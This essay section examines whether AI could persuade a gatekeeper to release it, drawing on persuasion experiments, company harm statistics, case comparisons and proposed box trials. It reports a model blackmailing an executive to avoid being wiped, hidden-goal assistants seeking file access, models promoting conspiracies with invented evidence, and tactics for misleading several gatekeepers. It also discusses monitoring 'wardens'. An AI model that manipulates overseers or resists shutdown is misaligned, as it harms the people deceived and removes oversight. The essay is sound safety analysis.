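If a chatbot persuades people no better than a stranger would, its success is more evidence about people than about AI. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), often cited under the name of co-author Philipp Schoenegger, compared chatbot and human persuaders in an experiment with 1,242 people. Some took a quiz and earned money for correct answers, while 354 others earned money for persuading them to choose a particular answer,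 which was wrong about half the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to persuade another group of quiz takers, and a control group took the quiz alone.

Quiz takers chose the answer Claude recommended 67.5% of the time and the answer a human recommended 59.9% of the time. When the recommended answer was wrong, they chose it 45.7% of the time with Claude and 35.4% with humans. People who took the quiz alone got about 30% of their answers wrong, so Claude's bad advice added about one mistake in every seven answers. A later test with another model, DeepSeek v3, found no clear overall advantage over humans, though the human results came from the earlier experiment.

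Claude's lead also shrank during the quiz, starting at about 13 points and falling by roughly one point per question. One reason may be that people caught it giving bad advice. After quiz takers stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they followed its advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. Catching a human persuader giving bad advice made almost no difference. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so it is less certain than the main result. If the finding holds, AI players in the box game benefit considerably from the rule that keeps gatekeepers from catching them in a lie.

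The humans in that experiment were ordinary members of the public. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited much more skilled persuaders, including four world debating champions. Across four experiments, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations without being told whether their partner was a human or an AI. In three of the experiments, the persuaders argued for positions on ten UK policy issues, and a control group talked to a chatbot about something non-political. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion compared with the control group, and how much further the AI moved it.

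| Human persuaders | Preparation | Their effect, in points | The AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 of the best performers in a tournament | About three hours of practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | Chose the issues and researched them for about eight hours | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | Two four-hour sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 | 4.1 |
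| 19 professional canvassers | Received the issues a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more facts, but their improvement was small enough that it could have been due to chance. The researchers also estimated each human's persuasiveness separately, and none of the estimates was higher than the AI's average.

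The AI's lead seems to have come mainly from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters, and its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and people could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up.

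This complicates the third part of the box claim, that getting out takes more than human intelligence. The AI beat the best human persuaders available, but apparently because it supplied more material than a person can type, not because it understood people better. A box could easily have the same limits on length and speed. Under those limits, the AI would probably lose its lead over skilled humans, but it would still be as persuasive as a world-class debater with a day's coaching.

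When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the shift produced by the AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the shift produced by humans had fallen from 7.3 points to a level indistinguishable from zero. Like SoundLogic's second thoughts after his game, this decay would protect a real box only if the rules required a delay before it was opened.

### Persuading without knowing the listener

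Chalmers expected a superintelligence to work out its keepers' psychology and choose its messages accordingly. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a current model does anything similar. Theory of mind is the ability to understand what others know and want. The study used a game in which a persuader had to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals by revealing facts about the proposals. The target knew some of the facts at the start and cared about some outcomes more than others. The persuader could see what the target knew and valued in half the games and had to ask in the rest.

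OpenAI's o3 first tried to persuade a computer program that changed its choice only when the facts it learned showed that another proposal better served its assigned values. The program would choose the proposal o3 was arguing for if it learned two particular facts, but a different one if o3 revealed everything. In later games the targets were people, who were assigned values at first and later used their own.

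| Target | Target's knowledge and values | o3's success rate | Human persuaders' success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Hidden | 6% | 29% |
| Program | Shown | 65% | 22% |
| People with assigned values | Hidden | 51% | 34% |
| People with assigned values | Shown | 66% | 35% |
| People with their own values | Hidden | 43% | 37% |
| People with their own values | Shown | 94% | 54% |

When o3 had to find out the program's values, it did no better than chance. It asked fewer questions than the human persuaders did and revealed about twice as many facts. The same approach worked much better on people, who volunteered what they cared about and could be swayed in ways that the program could not. When people's values were hidden, o3 persuaded them at least as well as the human persuaders did, although its lead could be due to chance.

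The samples are small. The 94% comes from 18 games, and the researchers had to discard more than half of the games with human targets, mostly because the target's first choice did not match the target's own values. OpenAI released o3 in 2025, and newer models may be better at asking questions. Still, the results suggest that an AI can persuade people without a good model of their minds, and that it does much better when someone gives it information about their minds. People who box an AI would therefore have reason to tell it as little as possible about its gatekeeper.

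In the large UK experiment, by contrast, personal information barely helped, perhaps because the task was different. Two specific facts decided each round of the game against the program, and a persuader who knew the target's values could identify those facts. A political opinion usually rests on many considerations, and a model that raises dozens of them will include some that matter to the listener, even without personal information about them.

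### False beliefs, corrections and refusals

A boxed AI might have to convince its gatekeeper of something false, such as that it is harmless. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested how well models argue for claims that are mostly untrue. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model then argued for or against it.

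The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards the researchers had removed. Belief in the theory rose by 13.6 points out of 100 when the model argued for it and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The changes were similar in the second experiment, which used ordinary GPT-4o, with a rise of 11.9 points and a fall of 12.9. On average, the model had no clear advantage when it argued for the truth.

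After hearing the case for a theory, people had a second conversation in which a model told them about the deception and rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered their belief by 19.2 points, to below its level before the first conversation. The correction came immediately, before anyone had acted on the belief or defended it to friends, so it probably worked better than a correction after weeks of conversation would. The result still supports giving a gatekeeper a second opinion before any decision takes effect.

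In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. Its arguments for the conspiracy theories then raised belief by only 4.6 points, while its arguments against them remained about as effective as before. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it did not really argue for it. When it did, it could still mislead people by selecting true facts that suggested a false conclusion.

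The last experiment used newer models, which the researchers allowed to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in the theory by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. GPT-5.2 argued for the theory in only 21% of the conversations where it was told to. More often it argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14.0 points on average. A capable model can therefore refuse to spread falsehoods, and whether it does depends largely on its developer. Such refusals protect the public from people who want to misuse the model, but they would be less reassuring with a boxed AI, because its keepers box it when they are unsure that its training has worked.

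### From opinions to actions

People can change a stated opinion without consequence, and they do not always act on the new one. In the last conspiracy experiment, participants also drafted social media posts before and after the conversation. Claude had raised their belief considerably, but the share who said they would publish a post supporting the theory rose by only about 9 points, an increase that could have been due to chance. Talking participants out of a theory changed their posts much more than talking them into one.

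Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured real actions by 14,779 UK adults. Some talked to a model about one of eight real petitions, and a control group talked to a model about something neutral. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive emails from the organisation. The persuasive conversations increased signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first experiment, they also led people to give about 8p more of a bonus payment to the organisation behind the petition.

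Across models and instructions, how much opinions shifted was essentially unrelated to how many more people signed the petition. Telling the model to supply facts about the issue was among the best ways to change minds but the worst of eight ways to get signatures. The best way to get signatures was a mixture of techniques, including emotional appeals and help with planning when to act. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. This suggests that it may be much easier for a boxed model to get a sympathetic gatekeeper to act than to win over a hostile one.

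In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 professional canvassers from a company that had raised money for Save the Children. Each of the 2,888 participants had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, Claude increased the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither conversation had any detectable effect on how much they gave. The canvassers had to type and could not be seen or heard, which may have hurt their performance more than Claude's.

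Shopping is a milder test of persuasion because the buyer often has no firm preference to overcome. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, let 2,012 regular readers of e-books choose one to keep. They had secretly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. When people used an ordinary search page that placed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose a sponsored book. When they used a chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8% did. When the researchers told the chatbot to promote those books, the figure rose to 61.2%.

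Labelling the books as sponsored and warning people about the chatbot only reduced this to 55.5%, a drop that could be due to chance. When the chatbot had instructions to hide its aim, 40.7% still chose a sponsored book, and fewer than one in six people noticed any bias. But most participants cared little about their choice. Around two thirds accepted a dollar instead of the book they had picked, whether or not the chatbot had promoted that book.

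Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) extends this work to decisions about money and health as well as public policy, with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. The model could change people's beliefs and behaviour when the researchers told it to manipulate them. But results in one subject or country did not reliably predict results in the others, and using manipulative tactics more often did not consistently make the model more successful. A transcript full of manipulative tactics, like some of Sydney's, is therefore weak evidence that the chatbot changed anyone's beliefs or behaviour.

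In all these controlled experiments, people risked only a few pence, an email address or a slightly worse book. The evidence about higher-stakes actions comes from individual cases without random assignment, such as James, who spent $900, and Lemoine, who lost his job.

### One determined person

The same average shift in opinion can produce very different outcomes. Suppose 100 gatekeepers each rate their willingness to open the box at 5 out of 100, and each will open it if their rating passes 50. If a conversation raises every rating by 9 points, they all end at 14 and nobody opens the box. If it raises ten of the ratings by 90 points and leaves the rest unchanged, the average shift is also 9 points, but ten gatekeepers open the box.

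Some studies report large individual changes as well as averages. In the first conspiracy experiment, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when the model argued against their theory, and 7% did when it argued for it. But these people had chosen a theory they were unsure about. Many of them started near the middle of the scale, where a 40-point change could take them from doubt to conviction without reversing a firm belief.

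Among people who initially opposed the position in the UK policy conversations, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. Of these results, this is the strongest evidence that models can change minds. But someone who mildly disagrees with a policy loses nothing by changing their answer and may even enjoy learning something. They usually haven't resolved to keep disagreeing, whereas a gatekeeper has made a commitment and knows that the other party wants them to break it.

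The conversations were also short. A typical policy conversation lasted 14 minutes. The gatekeeper in a box game must talk for at least two hours, and some chatbot users talked for months. Longer contact might weaken resistance, as it seems to have done with James, or give people more chances to notice bad arguments, as it did with the quiz takers. No experiment has followed a resistant person through weeks of persuasion.

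### The experiment that would test it

A proper box trial would pay each gatekeeper, perhaps £200, to refuse to release the AI for two hours, and they would lose all of it if they gave in. Before the conversation, they would state in writing that they intended to refuse and estimate their chance of giving in. To release the AI, they would have to confirm the decision on a screen showing how much they would lose, so that a trick or typing error would not count.

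The researchers would randomly assign each gatekeeper to one of three partners. The first would be a language model told to get itself released. The second would be a skilled human who plays the AI and earns a bonus for each success. The third would be a model that only chats, included because a few people may open the box out of boredom or curiosity whatever their partner writes. Comparing the persuading model with the chatting model would show whether persuasion works, and comparing it with the human would test whether getting out takes more than human ability.

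About 140 gatekeepers with each partner would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between release rates of 5% and 15%. If every gatekeeper refused, the payments would total £84,000, a modest sum for a large experiment. Even if none of the 140 gave in to the model, the true release rate could be as high as about 2%, which would matter for a system with many gatekeepers.

Experimenters could also vary the amount at stake at random to separate its effect from that of the gatekeepers' motives, which Yudkowsky's five games could not do. They could let some gatekeepers consult a friend or wait overnight, which the box game forbids.

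Money gives people a reason to refuse, but it does not reproduce the good that a real AI might offer. The researchers could partly address this by donating a larger sum to a children's hospital if the gatekeeper releases the AI. The model could then make an honest moral argument, and the gatekeeper would have a real benefit to weigh against the £200, although the experiment would still lack the danger of a real release.

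Giving the model a goal would leave the fourth part of the box claim untested, because that part concerns the AI's own goals. Another group could talk to a model that has been told it is in a box but not instructed to get out. The researchers would record whether its messages included a request for release and what it did after a refusal.

The conversations might have to stay private, as they did in Yudkowsky's games. Hackenburg and colleagues published 24 example transcripts but withheld the rest, because many contained personal data and because records of successful persuasion could help someone train a more persuasive model. Independent reviewers could check the unpublished logs instead. The participants should have no previous involvement in the researchers' cause.

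Nobody appears to have published such a trial with a language model. The nearest equivalent is *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026), a smaller experiment with 120 people. Each person made four decisions with the help of an AI assistant, which had a hidden goal in two of them. In one scenario, a coding assistant tried to get permission to read and change everything in the user's home folder. In the others, the assistant promoted a weaker job candidate, a risky business strategy or an investment with a high fee. Across the four scenarios, the assistant achieved its hidden goal 65.4% of the time.

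The people who gave an AI access to files had not promised to refuse and had no reason to think it should be confined, so their decision only slightly resembles opening the box. No human attempted the same persuasion for comparison. Someone who gives a coding assistant too much access may just be careless about permissions.

The experiment is more informative about a safeguard. Some participants had a "warden", a second model that read the conversation and privately warned them when it suspected manipulation. The warden could not block anything, but it reduced the manipulative assistant's success rate to 30.4%. It also made people warier of honest assistants, whose success rate fell by 8.6 points. The warden worked even though it was the weaker model, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to use a weak AI to help guard a strong one. However, neither model was close to superintelligent,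 and the assistant had no opportunity to persuade the warden.

### What the companies count

Experiments show what models can do when researchers tell them to persuade. Companies that run chatbots can see what happens in ordinary use, and two have published estimates.

*Who's in Charge?*, by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, analysed about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from a single week. Anthropic published it in January 2026. The paper used the word disempowerment for cases where an AI leads someone to believe something false about the world, adopt value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their own values. Since a single conversation rarely shows what happened next, the researchers mostly measured the potential for this harm. OpenAI's October 2025 estimates instead count people who showed certain signs in a given week.

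| Company | What it counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Conversations with severe potential to distort the user's view of reality | About 1 in 1,300 |
| Anthropic | Conversations with severe potential to distort the user's value judgements | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Anthropic | Conversations with severe potential to distort the user's actions | About 1 in 6,000 |
| OpenAI | Weekly users with possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07%, or about 1 in 1,400 |
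| OpenAI | Weekly users with signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15%, or about 1 in 670 |

OpenAI said that month that ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, which would mean that about 560,000 people a week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and about 1.2 million showed signs of heightened attachment. The two companies' rates look similar but can't be compared directly, because one is a share of conversations and the other is a share of users. Someone who talks to a chatbot many times a day has many more chances of a harmful conversation than an occasional user.

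Neither company's figures establish that a chatbot caused harm. Some of OpenAI's users would have been ill without ChatGPT, and mania may lead a person to use a chatbot more. In Anthropic's analysis, people often invited the problem by asking Claude to confirm a theory or tell them what to do, then accepted the answer with little resistance. They also tended to rate these conversations more favourably than other conversations. This pattern resembles the sycophantic loop in Lemoine's interview more than an AI working against a person's will.

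The companies also decided what to count and did the counting themselves, largely with their own models, and outsiders cannot check the conversations. OpenAI published its rates in an announcement that its latest model handled these conversations better, so it had an interest in how both the problem and the improvement looked. Anthropic had a similar interest in Claude's reputation, although it published unflattering findings.

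Even an impartial company would find such rare events hard to measure. If a classifier wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000, those mistakes would account for most of OpenAI's 0.07% figure. The classifier could just as plausibly miss real cases. James's requests for help with hardware and commands might have looked like ordinary technical support, and someone who believes they have made a great discovery may show no distress.

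Neither company has published how often its models produce requests to be freed, preserved or given more access, or how often the user had raised the subject first. These figures would bear most directly on the box claim. Both companies could estimate them with the methods they already use, and outside researchers could check a sample of conversations with users' consent.

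## The cases set against the claim

The columns of this table follow the five parts of the box claim in order.

| Case | Text alone moved the person | The person had resolved to refuse | The system was a superintelligence | The system sought release | One person could release it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box games the AI player won | Yes | Usually | No | As a role | In fiction |
| Lemoine and LaMDA | Yes | No | No | No | No |
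| Roose and Sydney | No | No | No | When prompted | No |
| The engineer and Charlotte | Yes | No | No | Briefly | No |
| James and ChatGPT | Yes | No | No | Unclear | No |
| Jane and a Meta chatbot | Unclear | Unclear | No | Yes | No |
| Gavalas and Gemini, as alleged | With voice | No sign | No | Yes | No |
| Small and ChatGPT | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Users and Spiral personas | Yes | No | No | Disputed | No |
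| #keep4o campaigners and GPT-4o | Unclear | No | No | No sign | No |
| A hired worker and GPT-4 | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Shambaugh and MJ Rathbun | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| A maintainer and Mythos 5 | No | No | No | No | No |
| Epoch AI's staff and Trajectory's agents | No | In effect | No | No | No |
| The attack on Hugging Face | Nobody asked | Nobody asked | No | By hacking | No need |
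| Persuasion experiments | Yes | Rarely | No | No | No |

Text alone changed what people believed or did in about half of these cases. *Levels of superpersuasion*, a sceptical essay from the LessWrong debate about how persuasive AI could become, gives a reason to have expected a weaker effect, which is that much everyday persuasion is an exchange. A car dealer can offer a ride in a cool car and an employer can offer a salary, but an AI limited to text has no money or status to give. The chatbots could still give attention and praise through text, and people like James also got a part in something that seemed momentous. A gatekeeper with good friends and satisfying work might want these things less.

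When text failed to persuade someone, that person usually had a reason to refuse and could check the system's claims elsewhere. Demir ran the code, and Epoch's staff knew who their colleagues were. The gatekeepers in the games could not check claims in either of these ways.

Very few people in the table had resolved to refuse, and their results differed by setting. Several resolute gatekeepers gave in during the games, while Shambaugh and Epoch's staff, who had something real to protect, did not. The real stakes may not explain this difference, because the cases also differed in the length of the conversation and the chance to ask a colleague. Shambaugh faced a hostile blog post instead of two hours of private argument, and Epoch's staff had opened their hotline to watch the agents.

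None of the cases involved a superintelligence, so they cannot show how much difference superintelligence would make. The chatbot episodes are weaker evidence than the AI-box games that superintelligence is unnecessary for such persuasion, because winning someone's loyalty is easier than getting them to break a commitment.

The cases differ most in the system's goal. The chatbots that talked about captivity had no tools and mostly let the subject drop. The agents that tried a new approach after a refusal had goals other than release, such as getting code accepted or obtaining test answers. Gemini would be an exception if the Gavalas complaint is accurate.

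An experiment described in The Spectator's *Why we must pull the plug on superintelligence* (2025) also comes close to the claim. Researchers told Claude Opus 4 that its servers would be wiped at 5 p.m. and gave it a fake email system with planted evidence of an executive's affair. To save itself, the model threatened to expose him unless he cancelled the wipe. But the researchers had supplied both the motive and the blackmail material, and no real executive had to decide whether to give in. The same article quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who says AI has no goals of its own. He may be right about inner motives, but a maintainer who receives a second message from a second invented colleague has the same problem whether or not the AI has goals.

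No case has a plain "yes" in the last column. Only people with access to a model's weights could release it, and no published case shows a model trying to persuade one of them over time. Companies might not publicise such an attempt, so the lack of a published case is only moderate evidence that it hasn't happened. No published case combines a gatekeeper who is determined to refuse, and has the power to release the system, with a system that persistently seeks release.

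### Many users and one gatekeeper

A rate of susceptibility that is alarming for a public chatbot can be almost negligible for a box with one gatekeeper. Suppose one chatbot user in 100,000 would act on the chatbot's behalf, as James did. A chatbot with 1.2 billion weekly users would then have 12,000 such users. A single gatekeeper drawn at random from the same users would have a 0.001% chance of being one of them, and a company would have to draw about 69,000 gatekeepers to have an even chance of picking at least one.

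No one has measured this rate. The nearest estimate comes from *In Search Of AI Psychosis*, for which the psychiatrist Scott Alexander asked readers of his blog, Astral Codex Ten, whether anyone close to them had shown signs of psychosis brought on by AI. He received 4,156 responses and counted 77 cases. He assumed that each respondent was reporting on about 150 friends, relatives and colleagues, or 623,400 people in all, which gives a rate of about one in 8,000. He rounded this to one in 10,000 a year, and put the rate of full psychosis in people with no earlier warning signs at about one in 100,000. As a check, he used the same method to estimate the share of Americans named Michael, and got 1.2% against a true figure of 1.3%.

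His survey counted people who became delusional, most of whom probably never acted on a chatbot's behalf. Some people who did, such as the #keep4o campaigners, were not delusional. The survey therefore suggests only that one in 100,000 is a reasonable figure to use in calculations.

The rate is also hard to apply to a gatekeeper. Most users ask a chatbot for recipes or help with an email and never have the kind of conversation that drew James in, but they still count in the denominator. A gatekeeper would face a system that was trying to get out, so their chance of yielding could be far higher than one in 100,000. On the other hand, the gatekeeper would know the system's goal, whereas James did not know that he was in a role-play.

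The number of people who hold a key matters as much as how susceptible each of them is. If each of 1,000 people can open the box alone and each has a 0.1% chance of yielding, the chance that the box opens is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. If three people must all agree and each has a 10% chance of yielding, the chance is 0.1³, or 0.1%. The second box is more than 600 times less likely to open, even though each of its keyholders is 100 times more likely to yield.

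### When gatekeepers fail together

Both calculations assume that people's decisions are statistically independent. Real gatekeepers would share an employer, a profession and perhaps a hope that AI will cure diseases, so their decisions would probably be correlated.

Suppose instead that there is a 5% chance that the AI finds an argument that would move all three gatekeepers, and that otherwise each yields independently with a probability of about 5.3%. Each gatekeeper's overall chance of yielding is still about 10% (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053). But the chance that all three yield is now about 5%, fifty times the earlier figure, almost entirely because of the shared argument.

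With 1,000 separate keyholders, shared weaknesses lower the risk instead of raising it. If each person's 0.1% chance came entirely from an argument that persuades either everyone or no one, the chance that anybody opens the box would fall from 63% to 0.1%, the same as with one keyholder. A developer who requires several people to agree should therefore choose people who differ from one another. A developer who has given many people separate keys would do better to take most of them back.

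Gatekeepers also stop being independent when the same AI talks to all of them. It can tell each that the others have agreed, and use what it learned from one refusal in the next conversation. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a politician whose AI falsely claims that a longtime adviser is undermining her. She hears the same from her chief of staff, reads a think tank report that supports it and receives angry emails from constituents. She takes these as separate sources, but they all trace back in part to the same AI. The essay is a thought experiment, but Mythos 5 tried a crude version of this tactic when it invented a German engineer who agreed with it.

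Letting gatekeepers talk to one another has benefits and risks. *Reviewing the evidence on psychological manipulation by bots* describes Solomon Asch's experiments, in which people judged the lengths of lines after actors had given an obviously wrong answer. About a third of the answers followed the actors when they were unanimous, but only 5 to 10% did when one actor disagreed. In a version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, 65% of people normally continued to the highest electric shock, but only 10% did after seeing two others refuse. One stubborn gatekeeper could therefore protect the whole group. But if the AI first persuades two of the three, the last one faces a united majority. It would be safer for each gatekeeper to record a decision before hearing the others'.

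The same review casts doubt on delays, although one would have helped SoundLogic. Consumer law often gives buyers a few days to cancel a purchase, but the review cites a finding that only about 1% do. A delay in which the box opens unless somebody objects would probably fail too, because people would rarely act to stop it. If the box instead stays shut unless the gatekeeper confirms the decision a week later, inertia helps keep it shut.

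Other AI models are not fully independent checks either. Gemini told Brooks that the discoveries ChatGPT had praised were impossible. But journalists later led Gemini into the same sort of delusion, according to *AI-Induced Psychosis*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

### Do the episodes vindicate Yudkowsky?

Some writers think the chatbots have settled the matter, because systems far below superintelligence already get people to act against their own interests. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that there is clear evidence "that humans are hackable by existing AIs", since some people wreck their lives for nothing more than a feeling of importance. Its author expects more people to become susceptible as models improve, and thinks an AI could start with the heads of AI companies instead of the public, because they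 are likely to be optimistic about AI and fond of what they have made.

That argument at least concerns people who could actually let an AI out, but no such person gives in during any of the episodes. A reader replied that the engineers and security experts who would be most useful to an AI seem surprisingly resistant to falling for one. Lemoine, James and the engineer who loved Charlotte all worked in technology, so the resistance is not complete. Still, none of them had any say over a model's weights at the time.

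The Spectator explicitly links the 2002 games to current chatbots, saying that a superintelligence might at first need to manipulate people, as in the games, and that "Today's AIs can already do that." Its main example is a chatbot called Big Sis Billie, which persuaded an elderly man in New Jersey to set out for New York to meet her. He fell in the dark while rushing for his train and died three days later. This is strong evidence that a chatbot can lead a person into danger. But the article doesn't suggest that he had resolved beforehand to stay at home, and the invitation had nothing to do with freeing the chatbot.

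People have overstated other evidence too. A comment on *My brush with superhuman persuasion* treats the engineer's infatuation with Charlotte as a successful AI-box experiment, although he had only speculated about what he might have done if Charlotte had been a real AGI. When the quiz experiment with Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, announced "Superpersuasion is here." Clark (2025), in *Import AI 414*, was right that Claude had beaten paid humans, but its lead was modest and shrank during the quiz. *My brush with superhuman persuasion* itself says outright that frontier AI is not yet superhuman at persuasion, though it calls the prediction that AI eventually will be trivially true.

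Part of the disagreement is about what "superpersuasion" means. *Levels of superpersuasion* separates five levels of ability: weaker than a good salesman, comparable to an ordinary human, comparable to a charismatic leader, something like hypnosis, and complete control of another person's behaviour. Its author would be surprised by anything beyond a leader's charisma tailored to each listener or applied to very many people. The essay compares a superintelligence limited to 500 words to a superhuman chess program with only half its pieces, which can lose to a mediocre player.

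The box claim does not depend on the top grade. If Yudkowsky's wins were genuine, a human persuaded some gatekeepers, and an AI with the charisma of a historic leader would presumably persuade more. An AI would probably need something closer to hypnosis to be confident of persuading nearly any resolute gatekeeper. The essay points out that hypnosis, as far as anyone understands it, works on suggestible people who are willing to take part, which describes James's situation better than a guard's.

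Yudkowsky draws a weaker conclusion from the chatbot episodes than some people who think the episodes proved him right. In *AI-Induced Psychosis*, he and Soares write that the models do not seem strategic about causing delusions. When ChatGPT has a hedge fund manager under its influence, for example, it does not get him to pay vulnerable people to talk to it. They say the cases of healthy people becoming psychotic provide "a small amount of evidence" about how easily AI might manipulate healthy people.

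Yudkowsky and Soares use the episodes mainly to support a different argument, that developers cannot reliably control what their models aim for. Chatbots will readily explain that flattering someone on the edge of psychosis is harmful, and then do it anyway. They kept doing it for months while their developers tried to stop them. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, their conclusion supports the worry behind boxing, that an AI may want something its makers did not intend, but it does not show whether the AI could talk its way out.

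### Credulity, illness and resistance

The opposite view is that the episodes are evidence only about unwell or credulous people, not about a gatekeeper chosen for resolve. Astral Codex Ten gives this some support. Of the 60 cases its author could classify, 19 involved a person who already had a psychotic illness, and another 19 involved a person with some other risk factor, such as drug use or an obsession with conspiracy theories. Sixteen people had merely picked up odd ideas. Only six had become fully psychotic without the respondent mentioning any earlier problem. The true number could be lower, because friends may not know about earlier problems.

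*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* anticipates the objection that many users would have become ill anyway, since about 3% of people have a psychotic episode at some point and ChatGPT had nearly 200 million daily users in August 2025. Yudkowsky and Soares respond with an imaginary man called John, who knows that flattery inflames psychosis but still flatters his most fragile friends. They argue that nobody should give John great power, however vulnerable his friends were. This is a good reply on whether the AI can be trusted, but it concedes a good deal on whether people can resist it, because the effect on fragile people is poor evidence of how an AI would affect a guard determined to keep it contained.

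But the illness explanation also implies a risk to healthy gatekeepers. Alexander thinks most people hold sensible beliefs largely because the people around them do. He compares heavy chatbot use to *folie à deux*, a rare condition in which an isolated person comes to share the delusions of someone they live with, and usually recovers once the two are separated. On this theory, a healthy person can also drift from sensible beliefs if almost all their conversation is with one partner, as a gatekeeper's would be if they spent every working day alone with an AI. A simple remedy would be for the gatekeeper to work short shifts and have colleagues to talk to.

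The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues more broadly that people resist persuasion. *How Gullible Are We?* (Mercier, 2017) reviews evidence that people check a message against what they already believe and trust a source according to how competent and well-meaning it seems. In his 2020 book *Not Born Yesterday*, he argues that mass persuasion by preachers, politicians or advertisers rarely changes many minds. 80,000 Hours, which interviewed him for its podcast, described him as believing that people are much too hard to influence, not too easy. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* agrees that writers have greatly exaggerated how gullible the average person is, but disputes his claim that deception is therefore rare and mostly unsuccessful.

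*Reviewing the evidence on psychological manipulation by bots* largely supports Mercier's view. Getting someone to agree to a small request before making a large one, a common technique in sales manuals, explains only 2 to 3% of the variation in whether people comply. Flattery reliably makes people like the flatterer, but much less reliably gets the flatterer what they want. The review concludes that extreme persuasion of individuals is unlikely to be a serious threat for now, and calls for more research on long-term dependence on AI companions.

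All of this is compatible with the figure of 12,000. If 99,999 people in 100,000 resist a chatbot, Mercier is right about people in general, but the chatbot still has thousands of helpers. His argument is most reassuring about a single gatekeeper, but even there it has a gap, because people trust sources that seem competent and benevolent, and a useful oracle would have spent months earning a reputation for both.

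*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that a persuasive AI is better compared to a trusted adviser than to a salesman. The adviser's advice has nearly always worked out, so one false claim attracts no special suspicion. A reader countered that human technical advisers are often biased and do have influence, but nobody would call them extremely persuasive. Politicians have learned to discount what experts say about the importance of their own field. A gatekeeper could likewise discount anything an oracle says about its own release, however good its advice on chemistry is.

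### The box that nobody built

A third view is that both sides of the 2002 argument misjudged the setting. They argued about whether a guard could keep the box shut, but developers later connected their models to the internet without a box or a guard. In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, another page on the book's website, Yudkowsky recalls that at the time of the old argument, optimists could still say that nobody would be foolish enough to connect an AI directly to the internet. In his account, the optimists were the ones who misjudged, because they had promised that there would be a box, while he had argued that a box would fail.

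Yudkowsky's recollection of the games on this page also differs from his 2002 protocol. He writes that he bet nothing against a gatekeeper's $20 and that the gatekeeper paid, but under the protocol the AI player paid a gatekeeper who held out. The terms he recalls would have given the gatekeeper slightly more reason to refuse, because letting the AI out meant losing $20 rather than missing a $20 prize.

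Some members of LessWrong blame the box argument itself. They say people who worried about AI became so sure boxes were useless that few of them pressed companies to use any, even though some developers might have kept a model offline for another year if urged to. No one can know whether such pressure would have outweighed customers' demand for connected models. But they are right that the reasoning was mistaken, because a box that a superintelligence could eventually escape might still have contained the Mythos 5 agent that Demir caught.

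This view also undercuts the vindication argument. If no one built a box, no one has seen one fail, so the episodes cannot confirm a prediction about gatekeepers. They do suggest that the debate may have been wrong to focus on the gatekeeper's willpower for twenty years.

### Two forecasts about persuasion

Two well-known forecasts, neither of which mentioned a box, said that AI would become highly persuasive before it became generally intelligent. In *Persuasion Tools* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, who researches the future of AI, argued that persuasion does not require general intelligence and that software could learn from millions of conversations which appeals work on which people. He labelled the essay speculation. He expected gradual progress, with defences improving too, and gave a 5% chance that the problem was more important than aligning AI with human aims.

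Kokotajlo predicted that chatbots would matter when they could barely hold a conversation, and he was right. He mostly imagined people deliberately using persuasive software to win converts to an ideology or to make money. In the LaMDA and GPT-4o episodes, the developers had not set out to make anybody believe in the model or campaign for it. The persuasion experiments look much more like what he described than those episodes do.

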